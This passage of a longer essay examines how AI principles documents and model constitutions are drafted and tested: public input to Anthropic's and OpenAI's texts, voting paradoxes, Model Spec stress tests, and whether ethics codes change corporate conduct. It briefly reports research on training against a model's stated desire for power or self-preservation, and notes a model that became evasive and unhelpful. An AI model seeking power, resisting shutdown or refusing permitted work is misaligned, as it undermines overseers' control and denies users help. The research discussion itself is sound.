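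A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match the sample by race, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start with, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

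The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One of the removed statements said the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. The researchers also merged similar statements and reworded the remaining ones as instructions for training. Dotan's warning about the influence of whoever condenses many views applies here, though Huang and colleagues reduced the risk by having several people work separately and by publishing the data.

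To choose among the statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups according to how they had voted. They then gave each statement a score:

**Score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B**

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each, and one with unanimous support in one group still needed 72.3 per cent in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process was a kind of majority rule, but the score prevented a large group from simply outvoting a small one. If group A contained 80 per cent of the participants, a statement supported by 95 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B would have 82 per cent support overall but would score only 0.285.

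A minority spread across both groups had much less protection. If disabled people made up 5 per cent of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

The score also filtered out disputed proposals. Two of the researchers' examples were that AI should prioritise marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. Neither is in the final list of 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints in full. The list does contain instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile", which almost anyone could support. Anthropic's own list had similarly vague instructions, including one to choose the "more ethical and moral" response, so public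 participation did not create the vagueness, though it did not remove it.

About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, on answers that are easy to understand and on the needs of people with disabilities. Four of the 58 principles chosen by a small group of Anthropic staff concerned harm or offence to people from non-Western or poorer countries, but the public's list, drawn from a representative sample of Americans, had no equivalent. Wider participation can therefore narrow what a document covers if the additional participants all come from one country.

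### What the trained models did

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with the largest improvement on disability. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both noticed little difference. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer.

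More surprisingly, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think it more often declined to give an opinion because the public had asked for impartiality. People may want an assistant to behave differently from how they would, so they would not necessarily choose a model that resembles them.

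The experiment tested the effect of the text more directly than the effect of participation, because an employee who wrote the same 75 principles alone would have produced the same model. The public supplied ideas that Anthropic's writers had not included, and the bias results suggest that some of those ideas were useful. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

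In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Gilad Abiri stresses that half of the ideas did not overlap. Abiri's main complaint is that Anthropic's 79-page constitution of January 2026 never mentions the experiment and uses none of its lessons. But Anthropic had already used one of the public's ideas in a product in 2024, when it added a principle on disability rights to the training of its Claude 3 models. One principle out of 75 is a small share, which fits the judgement of *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them.

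### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI asked people to judge particular responses instead of principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

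The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time, but random guessing would have agreed half the time if OpenAI compared responses in pairs. The model had also been trained on earlier data about human preferences, so its rankings might have agreed with participants' even where the Model Spec was unclear. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

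OpenAI's researchers, with help from AI models, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one accepted change. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows such content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the rule is the same for any politician, party or campaign. The new wording is clearer because "general" could have referred to either the audience or the subject.

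OpenAI did not accept two proposals that were more consequential. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and the company refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this, but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

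OpenAI may have been right both times. Participants judged one response at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million personalised messages. But the company still clarified its text where the public's wishes suited its policy and kept control where they didn't. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not object if OpenAI had misunderstood them. OpenAI did publish their responses, so outsiders can check how much support a rejected idea had.

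OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilot studies with a similar number of people. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

### Recording disagreement

Both experiments focused on points of agreement. Under a more recent proposal, the document would also record disagreements. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a country such as Denmark could write a constitution for a publicly funded AI model and keep revising it. A deliberative committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, meaning deliberately left open until someone uses the model in a particular setting.

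The committee would mark a provision as contested only if it found a disagreement about values that persisted after informed discussion and divided social groups, not just individuals. It would then print the minority's version beside the majority's and note who had proposed it and why. If one group's wording was the minority version in edition after edition, readers could see the pattern and ask whether other groups had taken control of the process. In the American experiment, by contrast, the statements about free speech and marginalised communities disappeared from the constitution.

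No country has tried this system, but Beltoff and colleagues tested it in a computer simulation where artificial citizens and committee members followed set rules. The constitution remained stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee members had good intentions. This is some reassurance against sabotage by the public, but less against a company or ministry appointing a bad committee. A simulation also can't predict what real Danes would add to the text.

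### Decorative and extractive participation

The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues argued in 2020 that participation is not a "design fix" for machine learning. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People often do the work without knowing it, as when they label images to prove to a website that they are human. Consultation may last only an afternoon and leave the organisers free to ignore what they hear. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected gain some power. Sloane and colleagues warned that organisations could present work or consultation as justice.

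Participation is extractive when an organisation takes people's knowledge or labour and gives them little in return. A company that asks disabled people how its product fails them may get free product research without giving them any say in whether it fixes the faults. Paying them would compensate them for their work but give them no influence. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) cites research by Kallina and colleagues which found that companies often involve outsiders for business reasons rather than out of concern for justice. A company that wants to sell to blind customers still has good reason to listen to them, but a company whose customers use its product to monitor people has less reason to listen to the people being monitored.

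Decorative participation makes the result look more acceptable without changing it, and participants can find it hard to recognise in advance. In consultations for *Framework Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), both organisers and potential participants asked how to tell whether engagement is meaningful. Beltoft and colleagues recommend that organisers specify how much power they are offering, using a scale that Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969. At the bottom of the scale, organisers stage participation to justify a decision they have already made. In the middle, they inform or consult people but have no duty to act on the answers. At the top, citizens share or control the decision.

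Most of the cases here belong in the middle. The Montreal researchers, the European experts and OpenAI's reviewers all decided what to do with the advice they received. The Americans on Polis had more power over their text, because their votes determined which of the remaining statements went into it, but the text governed only an experimental model. The wording changed each time, so none of these exercises was purely decorative. Researchers at BI Norwegian Business School doubt that businesses will solve AI problems through deliberation, because businesses are self-interested, powerful and better informed. OpenAI's refusals are consistent with that view, although its stated reasons were about safety.

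### Whether participation gives a document authority

A document can improve without becoming more legitimate. Abiri distinguishes legitimacy from transparency, arguing that publishing Anthropic's constitution discloses the company's intentions but does not make the company accountable to the people it affects. Even a good consultation has this limit. The 1,002 Americans resembled the adult population in several ways, so their votes are useful evidence of what other Americans want, but they were not elected to represent them.

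UNESCO's recommendation has a better claim to authority than the Montreal Declaration because governments adopted it, although not all of them face free elections. The Montreal Declaration drew on volunteers who mostly spoke for themselves. Its drafters hoped that deliberation would strengthen its legitimacy, and it probably did for people in Quebec who could have attended a workshop. They also acknowledged that the principles reflect the moral and political culture of the society that produced them, which gives people elsewhere less reason to defer to them.

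The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, arguing that wider participation is the wrong remedy. Much AI does not require democratic authorisation. A company that chooses a chatbot's tone does not rule over anyone the way a court does when it uses a risk score to decide who stays in jail. Where AI does involve public power, legislatures and regulators already exist to control it, so a new panel may duplicate their work. Participation also takes time and money, which favours people who have plenty of both.

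Himmelreich also warns that participants may overlook moral problems outside the question in front of them. For example, OpenAI says people in its survey judged requests for erotica without weighing children's safety or the danger of emotional dependence. Longer deliberation with expert evidence might reduce this problem, but it would cost more and fewer people could take part. Himmelreich would instead make the agencies and officials who already govern AI more democratic.

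Himmelreich's argument is a strong objection to treating a company's panel as a substitute for law. Abiri agrees that the authority to govern AI belongs in public institutions, but wants the public to help draft AI constitutions within them. Himmelreich's argument is weaker where no institution represents the people affected. For example, a Kenyan who uses ChatGPT cannot vote for the legislators who regulate OpenAI in Washington or Brussels. The Kenyans in OpenAI's survey did have some influence on the Model Spec, but only over the changes that OpenAI was willing to make.

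## Can a document be both specific and widely agreed?

Reformers want principles documents to be more precise and to be written by a wider range of people, but these aims can conflict. A new member of a drafting group may know of a harm that the others missed, but may also object to a sentence that the others would have accepted. If Mittelstadt is right that documents become abstract because drafters try to satisfy so many different interests, wider participation could make them even vaguer.

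### How unanimity removes specific sentences

Suppose a sentence goes into the document only if every drafter accepts it, and each drafter independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a specific sentence, such as "lenders must retest their credit models every six months". With n drafters, the chance that the sentence is included is 0.95ⁿ. Each drafter might have a 99.9 per cent chance of accepting a bland sentence, such as "lenders should use AI responsibly".

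| Drafters | Specific sentence survives (0.95ⁿ) | Bland sentence survives (0.999ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 52 | 7% | 95% |

The EU's expert group had 52 members. Suppose a group of that size started with 20 specific sentences and 20 bland ones, and cut any sentence that a member rejected. On average, it would keep one or two of the specific sentences and 19 of the bland ones, even though nobody preferred vague wording. The typical member would accept 19 of the 20 specific sentences, but different members would reject different ones.

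Published guidelines show a similar pattern, although nobody negotiated them as a set. Rudschies and colleagues found 49 principles in the 40 guidelines they examined. Only seven appeared in at least three-quarters of the guidelines, and even transparency, the most common, was missing from one.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that drafters object independently. If the 52 drafters belonged to four blocs that always voted together, the specific sentence would face only four possible vetoes and would survive 81 per cent of the time. Adding another member to an existing bloc would not make agreement harder, but it would probably add little knowledge. Reformers want to add people with different experiences, who are the most likely to object to different things.

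### Weaker tests than unanimity

Majority voting reverses the effect of group size, so a larger group is more likely to pass a specific sentence, provided most people lean towards it. If each drafter has only a 60 per cent chance of accepting a divisive sentence, more than half of a group of ten would accept it 63 per cent of the time, and more than half of a group of 52 about 91 per cent of the time.

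But as many as 25 of the 52 drafters might reject a sentence that the document presents as the group's view. That matters less in a parliament, because its laws bind the minority too. A principles document is usually voluntary, so a company that loses the vote can decline to endorse it.

As a compromise, the group could publish any sentence with no more than five objectors and name them. A sentence that each drafter has a 95 per cent chance of accepting would then get through a group of 52 about 96 per cent of the time. Readers would learn who disagreed, and a company could endorse the document without pretending to accept every line. The proposed Danish constitution for a public AI model would go further by printing the minority's wording beside the majority's.

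Drafters can also change their minds. If discussion cut each drafter's chance of objecting from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the specific sentence would survive a unanimous vote of 52 people 59 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives some evidence that this happens. Dozens of employees have written parts of the company's Model Spec, and the company was pleasantly surprised that they could often reach consensus, especially after they wrote down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Precision seems to have helped them agree, the opposite of what the simple calculation predicts. But they all worked for the same company, and staff from several departments approved the final text. Consensus would be harder to reach if the drafters came from a trade union, a police force and a rival company.

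### When majority votes contradict one another

Suppose three people are deciding whether a document should recommend banning a court's risk score. They all accept that the court should ban the score if and only if it has unequal error rates and such rates are unacceptable here.

| | This system's error rates are unequal | Unequal error rates are unacceptable here | So it should be banned |
|---|---|---|---|
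| Campaigner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Although each drafter has a consistent view, the group's position is inconsistent because both premises pass and the conclusion fails. A document that followed the votes would state that the error rates are unequal and that this is unacceptable, but would not recommend a ban.

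This is the discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002) illustrate in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with three workers who own their company. The workers are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the guard would work, and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. If the group followed its majority view on each premise, it would buy a guard that none of its members wanted to buy.

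A cleverer voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that, once a group has to judge two statements and their combination, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of consistent individual views.
- It gives every member the same weight.
- It treats every statement alike, so two statements with the same supporters get the same result.
- It always produces a collective view that takes a side on every statement, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from it.

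List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that majority voting avoids this problem when the statements are not logically connected. A list of headings such as privacy, fairness and transparency is therefore fairly safe, because supporting two of them does not commit anyone to a view on the third. A document that states facts, applies a standard and draws a conclusion is much more at risk, so making a text specific can create contradictions that a list of values would not have.

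Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. The three drafters could vote only on the premises and accept whatever followed, but they would then recommend a ban that two of them oppose. They could also let a chair decide, but the chair's view would then count for more than the others'.

They could also require a larger majority. With k statements, a group can't contradict itself if each statement needs the support of more than (k − 1) ÷ k of its members. For three statements this means more than two-thirds, so all three drafters would have to agree, and the document would include neither the premises nor a decision on the ban. A document of 20 statements would need more than 95 per cent support for each, or at least 50 of 52 drafters. A specific sentence that each drafter has a 95 per cent chance of accepting would pass only about half the time. Many sets of 20 statements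 have few logical connections and would stay consistent with a lower threshold, but a guarantee against every possible contradiction requires near-unanimity.

Discussion is the most attractive way out here, because one of the disputed premises is factual. If the lawyer concluded from the court's records that the error rates were unequal, the lawyer would support the ban and all three statements would pass. The campaigner and the engineer disagree about values, so records alone would not settle their dispute. List also suggests that contradictory majorities may be more likely in diverse groups, which is another way wider participation can make a specific text harder to write.

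Real drafting groups seldom vote line by line, and a competent editor would notice the contradiction but would still have to decide what to cut. Cutting the conclusion is politically easiest because no majority supports the ban, but it leaves the court with a criticism of unequal error rates and no guidance on what to do.

### Support for a principle is not support for a rule

The three drafters would all agree that the court should treat people fairly but, as Mittelstadt argues, that would not justify the narrower norms they derive from it. Each stage of specification needs its own defence. Imagine consulting 100 people about the court's risk score:

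| Step | People who accept it and every earlier step |
|---|---|
| The score should be fair | 100 |
| Here, fairness means equal false positive rates | 60 |
| A gap of more than two percentage points is too large | 40 |
| The court must stop using the score until the gap closes | 25 |

If the court suspended the score and claimed unanimous public support for its policy, the claim would be wrong, because only 25 people accepted the whole argument. Others might favour suspension for different reasons, but the court can't assume so just because they support fairness.

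The steps need different kinds of defence. Choosing equal false positive rates requires a moral argument against the other measures of fairness. The two-point limit also raises a statistical question, since a small court could see a gap that size by chance. Even a drafter who wins the moral argument could be wrong about suspending the score, because the judges' decisions without it might be less fair.

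Mittelstadt's argument allows for delegation. If the 100 people had agreed in advance that a panel would choose the measure and the limit, they would have some reason to accept its choices, even those they disliked. But that reason would come from their agreement about who should decide, not from their agreement that the score should be fair.

### Why a fair procedure does not make a rule correct

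People can have good reason to follow a decision they think is mistaken. The verdict in a fair trial binds the parties even if the jury got the facts wrong, and the loser can appeal it but can't ignore it. The fairness of the trial doesn't make the verdict correct, since people can be wrongly convicted after a fair trial.

The three drafters' votes also show that equal treatment alone doesn't make an answer correct. Voting on the premises leads to a ban, and voting on the conclusion does not. Both methods give each drafter one equal vote, but the two results can't both be correct. Still, if the drafters chose a method before they knew the result, it would be reasonable to expect the losers to accept the outcome as the group's decision.

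A procedure can still be evidence that a decision is correct. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if 51 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 7 per cent of the time. The drafters could check their reliability on error rates by comparing their answers with the records. They would find it much harder to check their reliability on whether unequal rates are acceptable, because they disagree about the right answers.

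The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness can't be the only source of a procedure's authority, since tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democratic procedures, though fallible, tend to produce better decisions than chance. A company that has consulted 1,000 people can therefore cite the consultation to explain how it reached a rule, and perhaps as some evidence for the rule. It still has to answer a critic who gives a reason to think the rule is wrong.

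### One principle or many

Model constitutions and specifications are the best available test of what detailed drafting achieves, because researchers can try the text on thousands of cases. An early Anthropic experiment suggested that detail might matter less than critics of vagueness expect. It used Constitutional AI, a method in which one AI model judges which of two responses better fits a written principle, and its judgements then help train another model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared principles aimed at particular faults, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with a single principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

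The single principle discouraged those faults almost as well. People who chatted with an assistant trained on that principle and on human judgements of helpfulness found it nearly as harmless as one that Anthropic had trained on a longer list of principles about harm. A version trained without those judgements was as harmless as the longer-list assistant partway through training, but became evasive and less helpful as training went on. More specific principles gave the researchers finer control over particular harms.

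The result doesn't seem to avoid the trade-off between specificity and agreement. Almost any drafting group could agree to "do what's best for humanity", but the model had to work out what that meant. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem", because the model's interpretation depends on its training data and will reflect a particular culture and period. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that any resulting bias could be hard to detect before people start using the model. Drafters who adopted this principle would be agreeing only on its wording, without knowing how the model would resolve their disagreements about its meaning.

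OpenAI argues that no model, however intelligent, could work out everything from an instruction to be "helpful and safe". In mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules because a correct answer exists, but many requests to a chatbot involve values people disagree about. The company also wants outsiders to be able to criticise its rules, so it tries to write ones that "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

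### Testing a detailed specification

The resulting Model Spec is far more specific than an ordinary principles document, but it still has gaps and contradictions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for them by creating requests that set one value against another. They started with a list of more than 3,000 values and had AI models write over 410,000 scenarios. One was a request for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

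Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured the spread of the scores. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In a random sample of scenarios, all five models failed to comply clearly in 1.1 per cent of cases. In scenarios where the models had disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1 per cent. If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the text. For example, under the Model Spec, models had to assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with harm. When a request could serve either legitimate research or an attack, answering could break one rule and refusing could break the other.

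The AI models that judged compliance also interpreted the text differently. Each pair of the three judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model provided one. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. The Model Spec required accuracy but did not specify whether an omission could breach that requirement.

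These figures do not measure error rates in ordinary conversations, because Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to be difficult. Disagreement between models is also only indirect evidence about the text. Models can disagree because companies trained them differently, and a real contradiction can go unnoticed if all the models resolve it the same way.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. They grouped related rules and had an AI model search each group for conflicts. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved it.

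The search produced 13 possible conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and another program will read the output. The model should translate without comment under one rule but point out false premises under another. In another conflict, a user wants explanatory comments added to code that contains a syntax error. The model should change only what the user asked it to change, but it should also produce code that runs.

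One of the five is doubtful. In it, a mother who has described putting her child at risk asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mother. One rule allows the model to be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another forbids flattery. The first rule only permits politeness, so a model that withheld the reassurance would break neither.

Five conflicts are very few for a document of this length. Ten headings, as in the Dumfries House Principles, form 45 pairs that could conflict, while 405 rules form 81,810. The audit may have missed some conflicts, and it compared only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec ranks its rules and the higher-ranked one prevails. Still, apparent contradictions often disappear on a closer reading. When Xie and colleagues dropped the requirement to prove each conflict, the AI model reported 221, of which the reviewers confirmed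 three. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. It could do this because each report identified two sentences and a case in which they conflicted, which would be hard to do with a document containing only general praise for fairness and transparency.

### Agreement among readers

A detailed text can make its readers agree about what it requires even if they disagree about whether it is right. Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, using definitions of harmful content at the technology company Cisco. They replaced a paragraph on each category with a long document of rules, exceptions and examples, which for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Pairs of AI models using the paragraphs disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending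 on the category and the models. With the long documents, the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 in every 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57.

People found the detail harder to use than AI models did. Three human reviewers using the long document on non-violent crime did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI models. The human reviewers sometimes chose a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without working through the rules. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 43 for the human reviewers and 38 for the models. Most principles documents are for people, so their drafters can't add hundreds of lines and expect staff to apply them consistently.

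AI models may also agree for reasons other than the text. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), a study of software specifications, found that implementers agreed on every decision the specification settled, even when they worked without it, because they already shared the same habits. Berlin and Swanda partly guard against this by giving the same models a short definition and a long one, so the fall in disagreement probably comes from the extra detail, though that doesn't show that the long definition is right. When Cisco's existing guidelines conflicted over whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, the company's staff debated the matter and made a ruling without needing the agreement of public figures or their critics.

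Even the Model Spec can be applied more accurately to individual cases with added guidance. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, gave an AI grader the whole text and, for each of 596 test requests, a short note on what compliance would mean. They report that the text should be enough in theory, but that the notes made the grading more accurate. OpenAI's models complied with the Spec on between 72 and 89 per cent of the requests, most of which were simple and everyday.

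### Rules that people can change

OpenAI avoids some disagreements by making many of its rules defaults. For example, the Model Spec discourages abusive language, but a user who asks for a mocking speech about himself can generally get one. People with different ideas about good manners can accept the same specific default because each can change it. OpenAI says it has relatively few fixed rules and a larger set of defaults, but in the inventory by Xie and colleagues, 205 of the 405 rules are at the two levels that users and developers cannot override. That count depends on how the researchers divided the sentences.

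Defaults work best when the person who changes a rule bears most of the consequences. They can't settle the dispute over the court's risk score, because the court has to apply the same fairness measure to every defendant, even if some prefer equal false positive rates and others prefer another measure.

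## Do principles documents change what organisations do?

Careful wording and a large drafting group achieve little if nobody acts differently because of the document. It is hard to find out whether anyone does, because we can't observe how the same company would have behaved without its principles. Researchers have tried using an experiment, surveys, interviews and counts of words. Google also unintentionally provided a test by publishing an unusually clear promise and deleting it seven years later.

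### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. The code covers many of the same topics as AI principles documents. The ACM intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it works as one.

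The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then worked through 11 short situations, choosing between two actions or answering that they were unsure. Most came from dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum, about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. The researchers had first tested a longer list on nine graduate students and favoured the situations that divided them.

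The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any situation. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only while it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 21 (43 per cent) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38 per cent) who did not have it. The code therefore didn't produce a large improvement in that situation.

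The experiment could have missed a smaller effect. With groups of this size, a test on one question is likely to detect a difference only if it is about 27 percentage points or more. Many companies would want a code that cut the share of developers willing to cheat from 40 to 30 per cent, but an experiment would need roughly 350 people in each group to detect that reliably. The largest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71 per cent of those with the code and 50 per cent of the others chose the first action. One gap that size among 11 questions could easily be chance, and the students showed nothing similar.

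Both groups read that their company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether a code adds anything to a general appeal, not whether a code is better than saying nothing about ethics. Participants only reported what they would do, and they had no deadline or manager waiting for an answer. Pressure of that kind might make a code useless at work, or it might make it more useful, because an engineer could point to the code when refusing. The experiment also couldn't test Seger's claim that years of discussing principles change a profession's culture, because participants read the code only once.

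McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields that found people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with developers. The closest thing to a general answer is a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, which pooled about 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. Once they allowed for other features of the organisation, they found that enforcing a code made a detectable difference but merely having one did not.

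A side result of the ACM experiment may be more useful to anyone writing principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This doesn't prove that knowing the story changed their answers, because students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. But a document that included real cases might work better than a list of values.

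### What people inside companies report

Surveys of AI start-ups give a more favourable picture. Boston University's *Ethics and AI Startups* (2021) reports that, among firms with ethical principles, 9 per cent had turned down business to follow them, 28 per cent had dropped training data and 30 per cent had dismissed an employee. These actions cost money, so some firms were doing more than improving their image. But the firms were reporting on their own ethical conduct, and a firm that dropped a dataset because of its principles might have dropped it anyway on a lawyer's advice.

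*Ethical AI development* (2022), from the same survey project, found that 58 per cent of the start-ups had principles. Those that shared data with high-technology firms and had experience of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, were more likely to take costly steps to follow them. Pressure from a partner or a regulator may therefore be much of the reason start-ups act on their principles. The link with data sharing may also arise because large firms choose careful start-ups as partners.

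In bigger companies, the people responsible for AI ethics often have little power over products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study, found that they had often expanded their review practices, but that these practices remained substantially disconnected from changes in what the company built. They could get a product changed by arguing that the law required it or that the fault made the product worse, but other concerns were harder to advance. An ethics specialist at the hiring-software company could probably get a discriminatory score fixed, because it might bring a lawsuit, but would have more trouble objecting to the sale of software that watches staff all day. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, adds that performance metrics discourage such work and frequent reorganisations disrupt it.

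Interviews like these are good evidence of how a company can publish principles without changing its products, but they can't reliably show how often this happens. People who agree to an interview may be unusually frustrated or unusually committed, and nobody counts the products that improved without attracting attention.

A shortage of tools no longer seems a sufficient explanation. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed an OECD catalogue that listed 938 tools in July 2025, including checklists, training courses and software for measuring bias. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools dealt with explaining a model's decisions, digital security or the environment, and educational tools were the rarest kind. Twenty-four entries were trust marks, which certify that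 a system meets certain criteria. Most of the marks focus on testing and monitoring an existing system, and give less attention to its planning or its data. A warehouse could therefore buy certified hiring software even if nobody had considered at the start what the software should measure.

Papademas and colleagues conclude that a wide gap remains between principles and practice. However, their data come from the OECD's labels in a catalogue, which records what people have made and listed but can't show whether developers use any of it.

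Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think "gap" is the wrong word for the relationship between principles and practices. The metaphor implies that the two are separate, that people move in a straight line from one to the other, and that both stay still while they do. Ruster and Davis did fieldwork with three start-ups that were rewriting their principles and practices, and found the two integrated and changing together. For example, a founder might turn down a customer on instinct and write a principle afterwards to explain why. A researcher who compared the company before and after the principle was written would find no change and could wrongly conclude that the principle was empty.

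This is a fair warning about cause and effect, but three start-ups that were working on their principles can't represent the industry. In a very small company, the person who writes the principle may also approve the product. In a company with 100,000 staff, an ethics specialist has to persuade a product manager who has other targets, and "gap" describes that specialist's problem quite well.

### Google's promise about weapons

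Google also changed its conduct before it published its principles. Its engineers had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. AP reported that Google published its principles only days after confirming that it would not renew the contract. Google ended its part in Maven because of pressure from its staff, not because of the principles.

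In the document Google set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They were hardly concrete, but a second list was more definite. Google would not design or deploy AI for:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, except that where there was a material risk it would go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
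- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause injury or directly facilitate it
- surveillance that goes against norms accepted internationally
- technologies meant for something that human rights or international law, as widely understood, would forbid

The first exclusion left the decision to Google's own judgement, and the third depended on norms that governments dispute. The weapons clause was the clearest, since an engineer asked to build a missile guidance system could see that it was forbidden. The clause did not clearly forbid selling ordinary cloud software to an army, because the principal purpose of such software is not to injure people. Google also wrote that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

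The principles do seem to have affected some decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also cited its lack of some necessary government certifications, so it might not have won anyway. The other well-documented case is closer to the earlier bank examples. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. After weeks of internal discussion, Google's reviewers thought the system could repeat racial and gender bias.

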